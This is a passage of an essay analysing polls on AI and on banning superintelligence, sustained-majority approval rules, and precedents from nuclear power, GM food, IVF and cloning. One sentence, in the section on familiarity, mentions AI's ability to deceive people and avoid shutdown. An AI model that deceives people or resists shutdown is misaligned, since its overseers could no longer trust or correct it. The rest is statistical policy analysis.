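FLI wants a prohibition and released the poll alongside its statement, so it had a reason to want a high figure. The headlines reflect that interest more than the questions do. Respondents read that supporters of superhuman AI expected "enormous benefits" and that critics warned of "extreme risks". They also rated six benefits and six risks, and majorities considered each benefit a good reason to develop superhuman AI and each risk a good reason not to.

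Some of the wording may still have raised the 64%. The description included the claim that superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. If the questionnaire followed the order of the published results, people had also considered human extinction just before giving their overall view. The answer options probably mattered more, because anyone who preferred normal business processes had to reject an option that sounds like common sense, confirming that something is safe before building it.

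The poll may also have made opinion look firmer than it was. Only about 4% of respondents fall outside the four groups in the table, but Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that around 20% of people choose "not sure" on some of Pew's AI questions.

An earlier poll unconnected to the statement found similar support for waiting. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 adults wanted companies to pause work on AI that would do most tasks better than people, until the rules were stricter, while 16% were opposed and 17% weren't sure. FLI's sponsorship is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 64%. But both polls tested support for a conditional restriction, and the polls on IVF and nuclear power showed that such restrictions are popular.

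### Later polls on advanced AI

Bryson Gillette polled Americans on superintelligence again in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% can't be compared directly with the 2025 figure, which was 6 points higher, because the 2025 poll covered all adults and let them make their approval conditional, while this one asked registered voters about companies building superintelligence at all.

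In the same month, Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters and found that 68% supported the Sanders and Casar bill, according to Common Dreams. The question covered both a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, so a supporter of either could have said yes. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. People can hold both views if they want ordinary AI to continue and superintelligence to wait.

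Questions about human survival produce even more varied results. YouGov found that the share of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. A 2026 YouGov survey put the figure at 41%, but it asked about "a technology" rather than AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the 30-point difference over 15 months may not mean that concern rose that much.

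The longest series of survey results on a hypothetical kind of advanced AI is about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports results from the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey. Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Neither 4-point rise is clearly larger than sampling error, but the total 8-point rise probably is. These figures exclude people with no opinion, so they are higher than the shares of all adults would be.

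The survey's results also depend on the sample. In 2024 the researchers also questioned 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 57% of them supported the ban. The 9-point gap between the two samples is larger than the rise since 2021. A sentient AI need not be superintelligent, so the series doesn't measure support for banning superintelligence. In 2023, 63% of AIMS respondents supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI.

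### Repeated questions about AI in general

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on AI opinion are rare. Pew's series is the longest on overall attitudes. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists six readings of a question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned or more excited:

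| | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Concern jumped by 14 points between the second and third readings and has barely moved since. Changes in method can't explain the jump because they came before or after it. The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, but Pew had dropped that description by December 2022. Pew added telephone interviews only after June 2024.

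Gallup and Bentley University have asked since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share saying it does was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The 2026 increase reversed most of the earlier decline, which had suggested that Americans were getting used to AI.

In YouGov's tracker, the share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. Pew found no increase in concern during this period. The share expecting positive effects in YouGov's tracker rose from 26% in June 2025 to 31% by April 2026, so its series hasn't moved steadily in one direction either.

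These pollsters disagree about the trend but agree that negative views outnumber positive ones. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys and found this in all of them. The size of the gap depends on the answer options. Many people choose a middle answer when one is offered (37% in Pew's latest survey and 52% in Gallup's).

Views on jobs have shifted more clearly. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 in Pew's surveys, and from 73% to 79% in a year in Gallup's. In Quinnipiac University's polls (2026), it rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. If many people do lose their jobs to AI, this belief is unlikely to fade as the technology becomes familiar.

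### Concern has not fallen as use has grown

*Polls* (2026), the news site Futurism's summary of a Pew survey, reports that 49% of American adults now use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 5,119 adults for that survey in February. Over roughly the same period, concern in Pew's other series went from 51% to 52%. Gallup also found that more people felt knowledgeable about AI in 2026 than in 2024, while attitudes had become more negative since 2025. So far, this is more evidence against the familiarity hypothesis.

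People who use AI heavily are nevertheless less negative about it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July 2026, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. People who like AI are more likely to use it, so use may not be the cause. Even if it were, the effect on national opinion would be small. If becoming a heavy user made people 25 points less likely to be negative, a 16-point rise in heavy use would lower the national figure by only

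$$0.16 \times 25 = 4 \text{ points}.$$

Bad news could easily cancel out a change of that size. Use may therefore soften some people's views without improving the average.

Familiarity with AI can mean using it or knowing what it can do, and FLI's poll shows that these relate differently to support for superhuman AI. Among Americans who were "bought in" to superhuman AI, 42% used AI tools every day. But 72% of people who scored high on a test of what AI can already do were not bought in, compared with 49% of low scorers. The test included AI's ability to deceive people and to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly reflects having heard about the dangers.

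### Whether any event has caused a break

The rise in concern in 2023 is the best candidate for a break in public opinion. Three events might explain it, none of them an AI accident. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks before Pew's December 2022 survey, and millions of people tried it in the following months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, and in May a group of researchers and company leaders warned that AI could cause human extinction. Pew has no data on concern between December and July, so its surveys can't show which of these events mattered or how suddenly opinion changed.

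No later incident has had a clear effect on these series, but most of them are probably too infrequent to detect a brief shift in opinion. Pew and Gallup ask their questions about once a year. Support for new nuclear plants recovered most of its loss within five months of Three Mile Island, so annual polls taken before and after a similar drop could show little change.

The only large and sudden change in opinion since 2023 seems to be about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Annenberg interviewed a panel in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. The share opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. Opposition to nearby data centres grew without people becoming more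 negative about AI, much as many Americans favour nuclear energy but don't want a plant in their area.

The Annenberg panel also shows that individual opinions are less settled than the averages suggest. The correlation between people's answers about AI's impact in the two waves was 0.64, where 1 would mean that their first answers perfectly predicted their second. Some of the instability must be random, since people may not choose consistently between "somewhat negative" and "equal". But in the panel surveyed after Chernobyl, the average was also more stable than individual members' opinions.

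### Parties and age groups

*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a reposted Pew analysis, reports that Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to feel mainly concerned about AI since 2021. But by June 2025 the two parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, after concern among Republicans fell by 9 points.

Democrats now seem more worried than Republicans, at least on some questions. In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The gap was much smaller on whether AI would be bad for the country (41% and 36%).

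These differences come from different questions, so they don't yet show that the parties are moving apart. On questions Annenberg repeated, the party gap on regulation went from 24 points to 22, and opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Still, party leaders have begun to take different positions, with Sanders proposing a ban and the Trump administration largely avoiding regulation. Opinion on vaccines divided sharply by party within five years, and opinion on AI could do the same.

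Party affiliation could also affect FLI's other condition, a scientific consensus on safety. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found in October 2025 that AI was not polarised, but that Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A scientific consensus might therefore reassure one party more than the other.

Young adults have become more negative than any other group in Gallup's surveys. The share of people under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. New adults replace only about a sixth of that age group in two years, so many young people must have changed their minds. Pew Research Center (2026) also finds that concern is still climbing among younger adults, while among people over 30 it rose mainly in the first two years of the series.

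Young people viewed IVF more favourably than older people did, which gave reason to expect support to grow as generations changed. Generational replacement could instead make the public more negative about AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. If that gap lasted, generational replacement would make the public more negative by about 0.3 percentage points a year. But views on AI have changed considerably in two years and may well change again.

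Superintelligence seems to divide the generations differently than AI in general does. In FLI's poll, people who supported superhuman AI were younger than average, and those who didn't were older. Pollsters therefore can't predict whether young people would support superintelligence from their worries about AI in general.

### Which earlier pattern this resembles

So far, public opinion on AI most closely resembles European opinion on GM food in the late 1990s, which turned negative as products arrived, without a major accident, and stayed negative. American concern about AI also rose quickly as it reached the public and then remained high. But few Europeans knowingly ate GM food, whereas half of American adults use chatbots. People can also worry about AI without rejecting it, and still want companies to develop it.

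The other precedents fit less well. IVF had majority support within two weeks of the first birth, and no survey has found anything similar for AI. Opinion on AI has not shifted suddenly, as opinion on nuclear power did after Chernobyl, and any party split over AI only faintly resembles the one over vaccines.

Pew's AI series covers less than five years, compared with 20 years for IVF in Australia and more than 30 for Gallup's series on nuclear energy. A few years of data from the older series would often have been misleading. American support for nuclear energy has both risen and fallen by about 10 points within five years. Support for childhood vaccination stayed level from 2015 to 2019, longer than concern about AI has, and then dropped sharply. The AI series are too short to show whether the present level of concern will last, whether years of use will reduce it, or whether today's young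 adults will keep their views. FLI's question on superhuman AI has only one reading, so it can't show a trend.

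## Requiring a majority for years before approval

A government that wanted lasting buy-in would have to poll the public repeatedly. Under a simple sustained-majority rule, it would lift a prohibition on superintelligence only if more than 50% of adults were in favour in every yearly poll for five years. The prohibition would stay in force during those years, because the Future of Life Institute's statement calls for one "not lifted before" there is public buy-in.

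### How sampling error affects the rule

Suppose true support stays at 52% and each poll questions a new random sample of 1,000 people. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so one poll shows a majority about 90% of the time. If the errors in different polls are independent, the chance of five majorities in a row is

$$0.897^5 \approx 0.58.$$

The rule would therefore turn down a genuine majority 42% of the time at the first attempt. After a failed poll, the count starts again. If $p$ is the chance of passing one poll, the average number of polls needed to get $k$ passes in a row is

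$$\frac{1-p^k}{(1-p)\,p^k},$$

which comes to 7 for a five-year window and 19 for a ten-year one. Doubling the window would nearly triple the average wait, even though nobody had changed their mind.

A government could instead average the five polls and ask whether the result is above 50%. The table shows the chance of passing each test:

| True support | One poll | Every one of five polls | Average of five polls |
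|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 10% | under 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 52% | 90% | 58% | 99.8% |
| 54% | 99% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Averaging the polls distinguishes support of 48% from 52% almost perfectly, because it amounts to a single poll of 5,000 people. But an average can hide a decline. Gallup's readings for nuclear energy in 2012, 2015 and 2016 (57%, 51% and 44%) average just over 50%, though most Americans were opposed by 2016. A rule could require both an average above 50% and no single poll below 47%. Steady support of 52% would pass more than 99% of the time, while the nuclear energy polls would fail because of the 44% reading.

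Repeating a poll reduces chance error but not a consistent bias. If a pollster's method adds several points to support, it adds them in all five years. A gap like the 11 points between Gallup and Bisconti on nuclear energy would affect the result more than anything in the table.

### When opinion itself moves

Now suppose that true support starts at 60% and follows a random walk. Each year's change is random and independent of earlier changes, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. The chance that support dips below 50% at some point within $T$ years is

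$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{10}{4\sqrt{T}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 10 is the distance to the threshold in points. This gives about 26% for five years and 43% for ten. Both figures include brief dips between polls. If the government measured true support exactly once a year, it would catch a dip about 18% of the time in five years and about a third of the time in ten.

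The starting level makes a large difference:

| Support at the start | Dips below 50% within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 58% | 69% |
| 60% | 26% | 43% |
| 65% | 9% | 24% |
| 70% | 3% | 11% |

The 4-point assumption is a guess, and the older series suggest it is too high over long periods. A random walk with steps of that size would typically end up about 22 points from its starting point after 31 years, but Gallup's figure for nuclear energy has stayed within an 18-point range since 1994. The figure seems to move back toward its average after rising or falling.

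But opinion can change more in a single year than the model implies. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of 5 of the 20 behaviours it tracks fell by 6 to 9 points between 2025 and 2026. With 4-point steps and ordinary sampling error, we would expect about two falls of that size. Three of the five (birth control, gambling and cloning animals) had been fairly steady for most of the previous 25 years.

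If opinion varies around a settled level, several years of polls measure that level much better than one poll does. But if opinion is a random walk, the latest reading predicts next year's support as well as the whole record does. Five years of majorities would then be reassuring mainly because support that stays above 50% for that long tends to end well above it.

### Applying the rule to the older technologies

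The next table applies the five-year rule to the polls on IVF, nuclear power, GM food and vaccines. The GM food figures are acceptance ratios, and the others are percentages of everyone questioned.

| | Polls | What the rule would have decided | Support afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVF for married couples, Australia | 14 in 20 years | Approve in about 1985 | Rose to 86% by 2001 |
| IVF, US | Too few | Unknown (60% in 1978) | 82% called it morally acceptable in 2024 |
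| Building nuclear plants, US | Too few | Refuse in 1979, if the window opened in 1977 | Fell to 34% by 1986 |
| Using nuclear energy, US | Nearly enough | Approve by 2014 | 44% in 2016, 61% in 2025 |
| Restarting reactors, Japan | Yearly | Refuse so far | 51% in 2026 |
| GM food, Netherlands and Finland | Too few | Approve by 2002 | 27% and 38% in 2005 |
| GM food, Spain | Too few | Approve by 2002 | 35% in 2010 |
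| GM food, UK | Too few | Refuse in 1999 | 44% in 2010 |
| Requiring childhood vaccines, US | Too few | Probably approve in the 1990s | 51% in 2024 |

If support for using nuclear energy stayed above 50% between Gallup's readings of 2010, 2011, 2012 and 2015, a window that opened in 2010 would have led to approval in 2014, two years before Gallup found a majority opposed. GM food in the Netherlands and Finland would have lost its majority within three years of approval. A ten-year window would have prevented both GM food approvals, but it would also have delayed IVF in Australia until about 1990, even though a large majority had wanted it all along.

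Four of the six approvals in the table (counting the Netherlands and Finland separately) came before the loss of a majority. That is a poor record for the rule, but it shouldn't be treated as a failure rate, because three of the four cases are GM food in EU countries over the same period, measured only every three to five years. In the fourth, the majority later came back.

The result can depend heavily on how a rule treats undecided people, as in Japan. In 2024, exactly 50% of Asahi's respondents supported restarting reactors and 35% were against. Despite that 15-point lead, a rule requiring support from more than half of all adults would have reset its count that year. If the rule excluded people without an opinion, it could approve restarts in 2027, five polls after supporters first moved ahead.

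### Human cloning and the choice of cases

These technologies aren't a representative sample. People still write about IVF because opinion seemed to become more favorable, and about nuclear power because support collapsed after accidents. Pollsters also tend to stop asking about a technology once nobody argues about it, so the technologies with long polling records are likely to be the contentious ones. The table therefore probably exaggerates how often a long-held majority disappears.

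Human cloning may be an example of stable opinion. In 1997, just after scientists announced Dolly the sheep, Gallup found that 88% of Americans thought cloning humans would be morally wrong. Gallup has since asked about it in 25 of the 26 years from 2001 to 2026:

| | 2001 | 2010 | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning humans is morally acceptable | 7% | 9% | 16% | 9% |
| Cloning humans is morally wrong | 88% | 88% | 81% | 86% |
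| Cloning animals is morally acceptable | 31% | 31% | 40% | 27% |

Acceptance of human cloning roughly doubled by 2018 and then fell most of the way back. It never came close to a majority, so requiring a majority for any period from one to 25 years would have blocked approval. The length of the required period matters only when opinion is near the threshold.

The series is a limited comparison because it shows stable rejection, and stable approval may be harder to keep, as the panel studied after Chernobyl suggested for nuclear power. Acceptance of around 10% also has little room to fall. Americans' support also depended on the purpose of cloning. In the early 2000s, 59% favoured cloning human organs or body parts for transplants, while 8% favoured cloning to produce a baby.

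Ronald Bailey's prediction that people would accept human cloning as they had accepted IVF has not come true so far. His defenders could reply that nobody is known to have cloned a person, so the public has had no healthy child to judge by. If that is the reason, banning a technology might keep the public opposed to it by preventing the evidence that could change people's minds. Opinion on animal cloning counts against this argument, because scientists have been cloning animals since the 1990s and fewer Americans accept it now than in 2001.

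### Rules that already test consent over time

Nevada has the closest real equivalent to a sustained-majority rule. Since 1962, any constitutional amendment proposed by citizens there has had to win two general elections in a row. Ballotpedia's *Voters in Nevada must approve Question 6, related to abortion* (2024) reports that voters had approved 13 of the 17 amendments that faced a second vote by 2024. In November 2026 they approved two more for the second time, on abortion rights and voter ID (Nevada Public Radio, *Aaron Ford wins, Nevada ballot measures pass and midterm turnout surges*, 2026), bringing the total to 15 of 19.

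Support fell between the two votes for 14 of the first 17 amendments, and the average change across all 17 was a drop of 8.7 points. Part of this drop is regression to the mean. Only amendments that passed the first time reach a second vote, so the group includes some that did unusually well the first time, perhaps because of who turned out. If the window for a sustained-majority rule opened as soon as a poll showed a majority, support would probably slip afterwards for the same reason, even if nothing had happened to change people's minds.

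The largest reversal had a more obvious cause. In 2016, 72.4% of Nevadans voted to replace the state's electricity monopoly with a competitive market, but two years later only 32.9% did, according to the Guinn Center's *Recapping the 2018 General Election Ballot Initiatives in Nevada*. Snyder and Rindels (2018), in *Voters reject energy choice ballot question*, describe the measure as the most expensive ballot question in Nevada's history, with millions of dollars of advertising. A majority of more than 70% gave little protection against a well-funded campaign on a complicated subject that few voters had thought about. Superintelligence is at least as complicated and has richer interests behind it.

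Other places test consent through their parliaments. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, a chapter comparing amendment rules around the world, describes countries where two successive parliaments must approve an amendment, with an election between them. In Greece, one parliament needs a simple majority and the other three-fifths, in either order. A left-wing government began a revision before the 2019 election, and a right-wing majority finished it in the new parliament, which adopted some of the proposed changes but dropped others, including the separation of church and state.

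In Belgium, one parliament names the constitutional articles to be revised, and the next one needs a two-thirds majority to change them. A package of reforms to ease tensions between French and Dutch speakers passed the first stage in 1965, but the governing coalition lost its two-thirds majority in the election that followed, and the second vote never took place. The delay forced a later government to negotiate with its opponents and win over more parties before it passed a major reform in December 1970.

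An election can test whether support survives a change of power, which polls taken under one government can't do. Any five-year period in the United States would include a presidential election, which seems useful given how quickly Democrats lost trust in the CDC after one. But people vote on many issues at once, so an election is an imprecise measure of opinion on any one of them.

Politicians can also waive such rules. The Belgian parliament elected in 2010 adopted a temporary provision that let it revise a list of constitutional articles without calling another election first, though it still needed two-thirds majorities. A government impatient for superintelligence could shorten the required period in much the same way, unless changing the rule required the same sustained majority as the approval itself.

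### Switzerland's five-year ban

On 27 November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops. Times Higher Education (2005) reported that 55.6% were in favour and that the result was unpopular with the government and parliament. The ban gave a national research programme time to study the risks and benefits. It was due to end in November 2010, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*.

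Voters approved the ban for five years, and parliament has since extended it several times. The first extension ran to November 2013. Swissinfo's *GMO moratorium extended for three years* reports that opponents thought it would damage Switzerland's position as a research centre. AgbioInvestor's *Switzerland Extends Genetic Engineering Moratorium* (2021) describes another, to the end of 2025, during which parliament refused to exempt genome editing. The latest, in June 2025, runs to the end of 2030, when the ban will have lasted 25 years, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*.

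FLI's prohibition would be even easier to prolong than the Swiss ban, because it would continue until somebody lifted it, while the Swiss ban expires on a fixed date unless parliament renews it. Before the latest Swiss renewal, a parliamentary committee wanted two more years, and the government persuaded it to accept five. Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reports that the lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42 and that the purpose was to gain time. Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years* reports that the government was then drafting a separate law on new plant-breeding methods.

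Public opinion gave the Swiss parliament little reason to lift the moratorium, since only about one in five Swiss people with a view supported GM food in 2010. This history therefore doesn't prove that temporary bans outlast public opposition. But the law never stated what level of support, or what research finding, would be enough to end the moratorium. A sustained-majority rule would at least give both sides a clear test. The Swiss moratorium also exempts field trials and the sale of GM food, so scientists and shoppers can in principle learn about the technology while it lasts, whereas a ban on developing superintelligence would allow no equivalent trial.

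### What a waiting period gains and costs

The main argument for requiring a majority over several years is that it filters out passing moods. In the months after Three Mile Island, a government relying on a single Harris poll could have found either support for new nuclear plants or opposition to them, depending on which poll it used. The case is stronger for superintelligence than for reactors, because a country can close a reactor it regrets building, whereas approval of superintelligence might be irreversible. If a delay turns out to be a mistake, people go without the benefits for some years but can still enjoy them later if the decision changes.

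But during a five-year delay, people could die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured, and those deaths would be as irreversible as a mistaken approval. How to weigh the two risks depends on how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe, which polls can't establish.

The every-poll rule also gives opponents an advantage that grows with the length of the window, because a single poll without majority support restarts the count. When opinion is close to even, this allows a minority to keep the ban in place for decades without persuading anyone. Some people will regard that as appropriate caution about a dangerous technology. Averaging the polls would remove most of the advantage while still requiring support to last.

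Campaigns are harder to judge. A company that wanted approval would have to advertise for five years, which costs more than influencing one poll. Opponents could block approval for less by saving their money for the weeks before a single poll. The pollster could make this harder by spreading interviews throughout the year or keeping the dates secret.

The strongest objection may be that people can't get used to a technology that is prohibited. During a ban on superintelligence, five annual polls would measure views of something nobody had seen, unlike the polls on IVF. The public would still learn about AI in general, because Scher and colleagues' treaty would preserve access to existing systems and allow specialised ones such as self-driving cars. But it is doubtful that this would make people more willing to approve superintelligence, since Americans have not become less concerned about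 AI as its use has grown.

### The window and forecasts of AI progress

A window starting in early 2027 would require polls in each year to 2031. Recent forecasts suggest that AI could change a great deal in that time. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI may develop. All of the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to superintelligence as FLI defines it. Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluator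 METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

Other experts expect much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that beats highly skilled professionals at most of their non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100 and, if so, expected this in 2050. Superintelligence would presumably come later, so on that view a five-year window would be a minor delay.

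Recent results support the faster forecasts. The same experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts had underestimated progress and that superforecasters had done worse.

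If the faster forecasts are right, a five-year test of opinion can work only as a condition for lifting an existing ban. If governments waited for the results before acting, companies could build superintelligence years before the fifth poll. For the same reason, governments couldn't require five years of majority support for the ban before imposing it.

Once a ban exists, the window need not lengthen it. One of the conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting restrictions is a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend. They think even a five-year halt might be too short. Yearly polls could run during that work, and the two conditions might be met at about the same time. But respondents to the first few polls would have to decide whether to approve superintelligence before scientists had shown it to be safe. Starting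 the window only after a scientific consensus would produce better-informed answers but take five more years.

Waiting also makes a ban harder to enforce if research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. Over five years that is

$$3^5 = 243,$$

so a project that needed 24,300 chips at the start of the window would need about 100 at the end. Their treaty would restrict research to prevent this, which means that a longer window requires controls on scientists as well as on computer chips.

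## Losing the majority after approval

A technology that passed a five-year test could still lose its majority in the sixth year, and the public would need a way to withdraw its approval. Sweden, Italy, Germany and Switzerland each decided to give up nuclear power, and all except Germany have since reversed that decision or started to.

### Four countries that gave up nuclear power

| | Decision | Time since the last major accident | Reactors closed as a result | Law in late 2026 |
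|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Referendum, March 1980 | 1 year | Two of 12, in 1999 and 2005 | Allows new reactors |
| Italy | Referendums, November 1987 and June 2011 | 19 months and 3 months | All, by 1990 | Tells the government to write rules for new plants |
| Germany | Act of parliament, June 2011 | Under 4 months | All 17, from 2011 to 2023 | Bars new power reactors |
| Switzerland | Referendum, May 2017 | 6 years | None | Bars new reactors until at least a vote in February 2027 |

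All three options in Sweden's 1980 referendum would have phased out nuclear power. Two of them, which together won 58%, would complete and use up to 12 reactors, then phase them out as the country's need for electricity allowed. The third, with 38.7%, would have closed all reactors within ten years. Parliament set a deadline of 2010 for the phase-out. Only six of the 12 reactors were running at the time of the vote, and Sweden started the other six after deciding to phase out nuclear power.

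The vote may not have reflected a lost majority. Bauer and colleagues cite research in which Swedish opinion became more favourable after Three Mile Island. Swedish governments forced only two reactors to close, and owners shut another four by the end of 2020, mainly for business reasons. In 2010, parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors. By autumn 2022, more than half of Swedes polled by Novus supported building new reactors if necessary, and in November 2023 parliament voted to remove the limits on how many reactors companies could build and where.

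In 1987, Italians voted on whether to repeal laws that let the government choose sites for nuclear plants, paid towns that accepted one, and let the state electricity company work on reactors abroad. About 80% voted for repeal, according to Vinciguerra (2026) in *Sì Nucleare, approvato il ddl a 40 anni dal referendum*. Closing plants wasn't on the ballot, but the government took the result as a rejection of nuclear power. It closed the Latina plant that December, stopped work at Trino and later converted an almost complete nuclear plant at Montalto di Castro into a conventional one, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*.

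A later government tried to revive nuclear power, and Italians voted on its plans three months after Fukushima. World Nuclear News' *Italy says no* (2011) reports a turnout of 54.79%, with 94.05% against new reactors. About 51% of all eligible voters therefore rejected them, which would have been enough even under a rule that counted abstainers. Grasso and Meloni (2011) link both of Italy's votes to nuclear accidents in *Cherno-shima, i.e., Italy and Nuclear Energy: For Every Accident, a Referendum*.

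Italian opinion has softened since, though how far depends on the poll. In June 2021, a third of Italians favoured reconsidering nuclear energy (World Nuclear News, *Italian government introduces draft bill on nuclear energy*). In November 2024, the polling firm SWG asked 800 people how they would vote on building new plants. 48% said they would vote in favour and 24% against, while 28% didn't know (SiS FVG, *Percezione tra l'opinione pubblica del nucleare e dei nuovi reattori*, 2025). Only 21% were certain to vote in favour. Four months earlier, environmental groups had published an Ipsos poll in which 75% rejected nuclear power as a solution. The two results differ so much because the answer most people chose in the Ipsos poll also called nuclear power too dangerous and poor value, and because the two published answers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for the undecided (Il Sole 24 Ore,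 *Ipsos survey*).

On 23 September 2026 the Italian Senate gave final approval to a law on the return of nuclear power, by 81 votes to 51. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that the law authorises no plants and names no sites. It gives the government 12 months to write the rules. Choosing sites may be the hardest part, since a 2023 SWG poll found that 59% of Italians would accept a new reactor 500 kilometres from home, but only 35% would accept one 20 kilometres away.

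### German opinion when the last reactors closed

In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. Days after the Fukushima accident it suspended the oldest reactors, and on 30 June 2011 the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close eight reactors permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022. Bauer and colleagues call the German and Swiss phase-outs a direct response to Fukushima, but they also cite a study that found policy changed only where several factors had made a country "ripe for change". Germany fits that description because an earlier government had legislated a phase-out in 2002.

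Because of the energy crisis of 2022, the government let the last three reactors run until 15 April 2023. In a poll that month for the public broadcaster ARD, 59% of Germans called the decision to give up nuclear power wrong and 34% called it right. In a YouGov poll that offered more choices, 26% wanted the three reactors closed on schedule and 65% wanted them to run longer, but only 33% wanted to keep them indefinitely. The other 32% wanted a limited extension.

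Adults under 35, all born after Chernobyl, were the exception in the ARD poll, with more supporting the phase-out than opposing it. If memories of the accident were the main reason for opposing nuclear power, this group should have supported the phase-out least.

Public opinion did not shift in favour of the closures after they happened. In 2025 a survey for the price-comparison website Verivox found that 55% of respondents favoured a return to nuclear power. But German law has barred licences for new power reactors since 2002, and the old plants are being dismantled. Demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in October 2025.

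### The Swiss vote of February 2027

Swiss voters backed a nuclear phase-out in 2017 with 58% in favour, according to World Radio Switzerland. The law has banned new plants since January 2018 but set no closing date for existing ones. World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026) reports that four reactors still produce about a third of the country's electricity and can run for as long as they are safe.

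Parliament has now voted to lift the ban, although the lower house had earlier sent the proposal back, by 100 votes to 97, to find out who would pay for a new plant. Opponents needed 50,000 signatures to force a referendum and said they had collected more than 131,800. The vote will be held on 28 February 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*.

The result looks uncertain. An online poll in September 2024 found 53% in favour of lifting the ban. SRF's *Atomkraft* reports that in spring 2026 the research institute gfs.bern found 50% in favour and 44% against among 1,015 voters. SRF gives the margin of error as 3.1 points, but that applies to each percentage separately. The margin on the difference between them is

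$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.50 + 0.44 - (0.50-0.44)^2}{1015}} \approx 0.06,$$

or 6 points, which is as large as the lead itself. The electricity industry's association commissioned the poll and has since joined the campaign to lift the ban. Urs Bieri of gfs.bern does not see a new consensus either, and told SRF that the public is split in half much as it was before.

### Slow laws and slow construction

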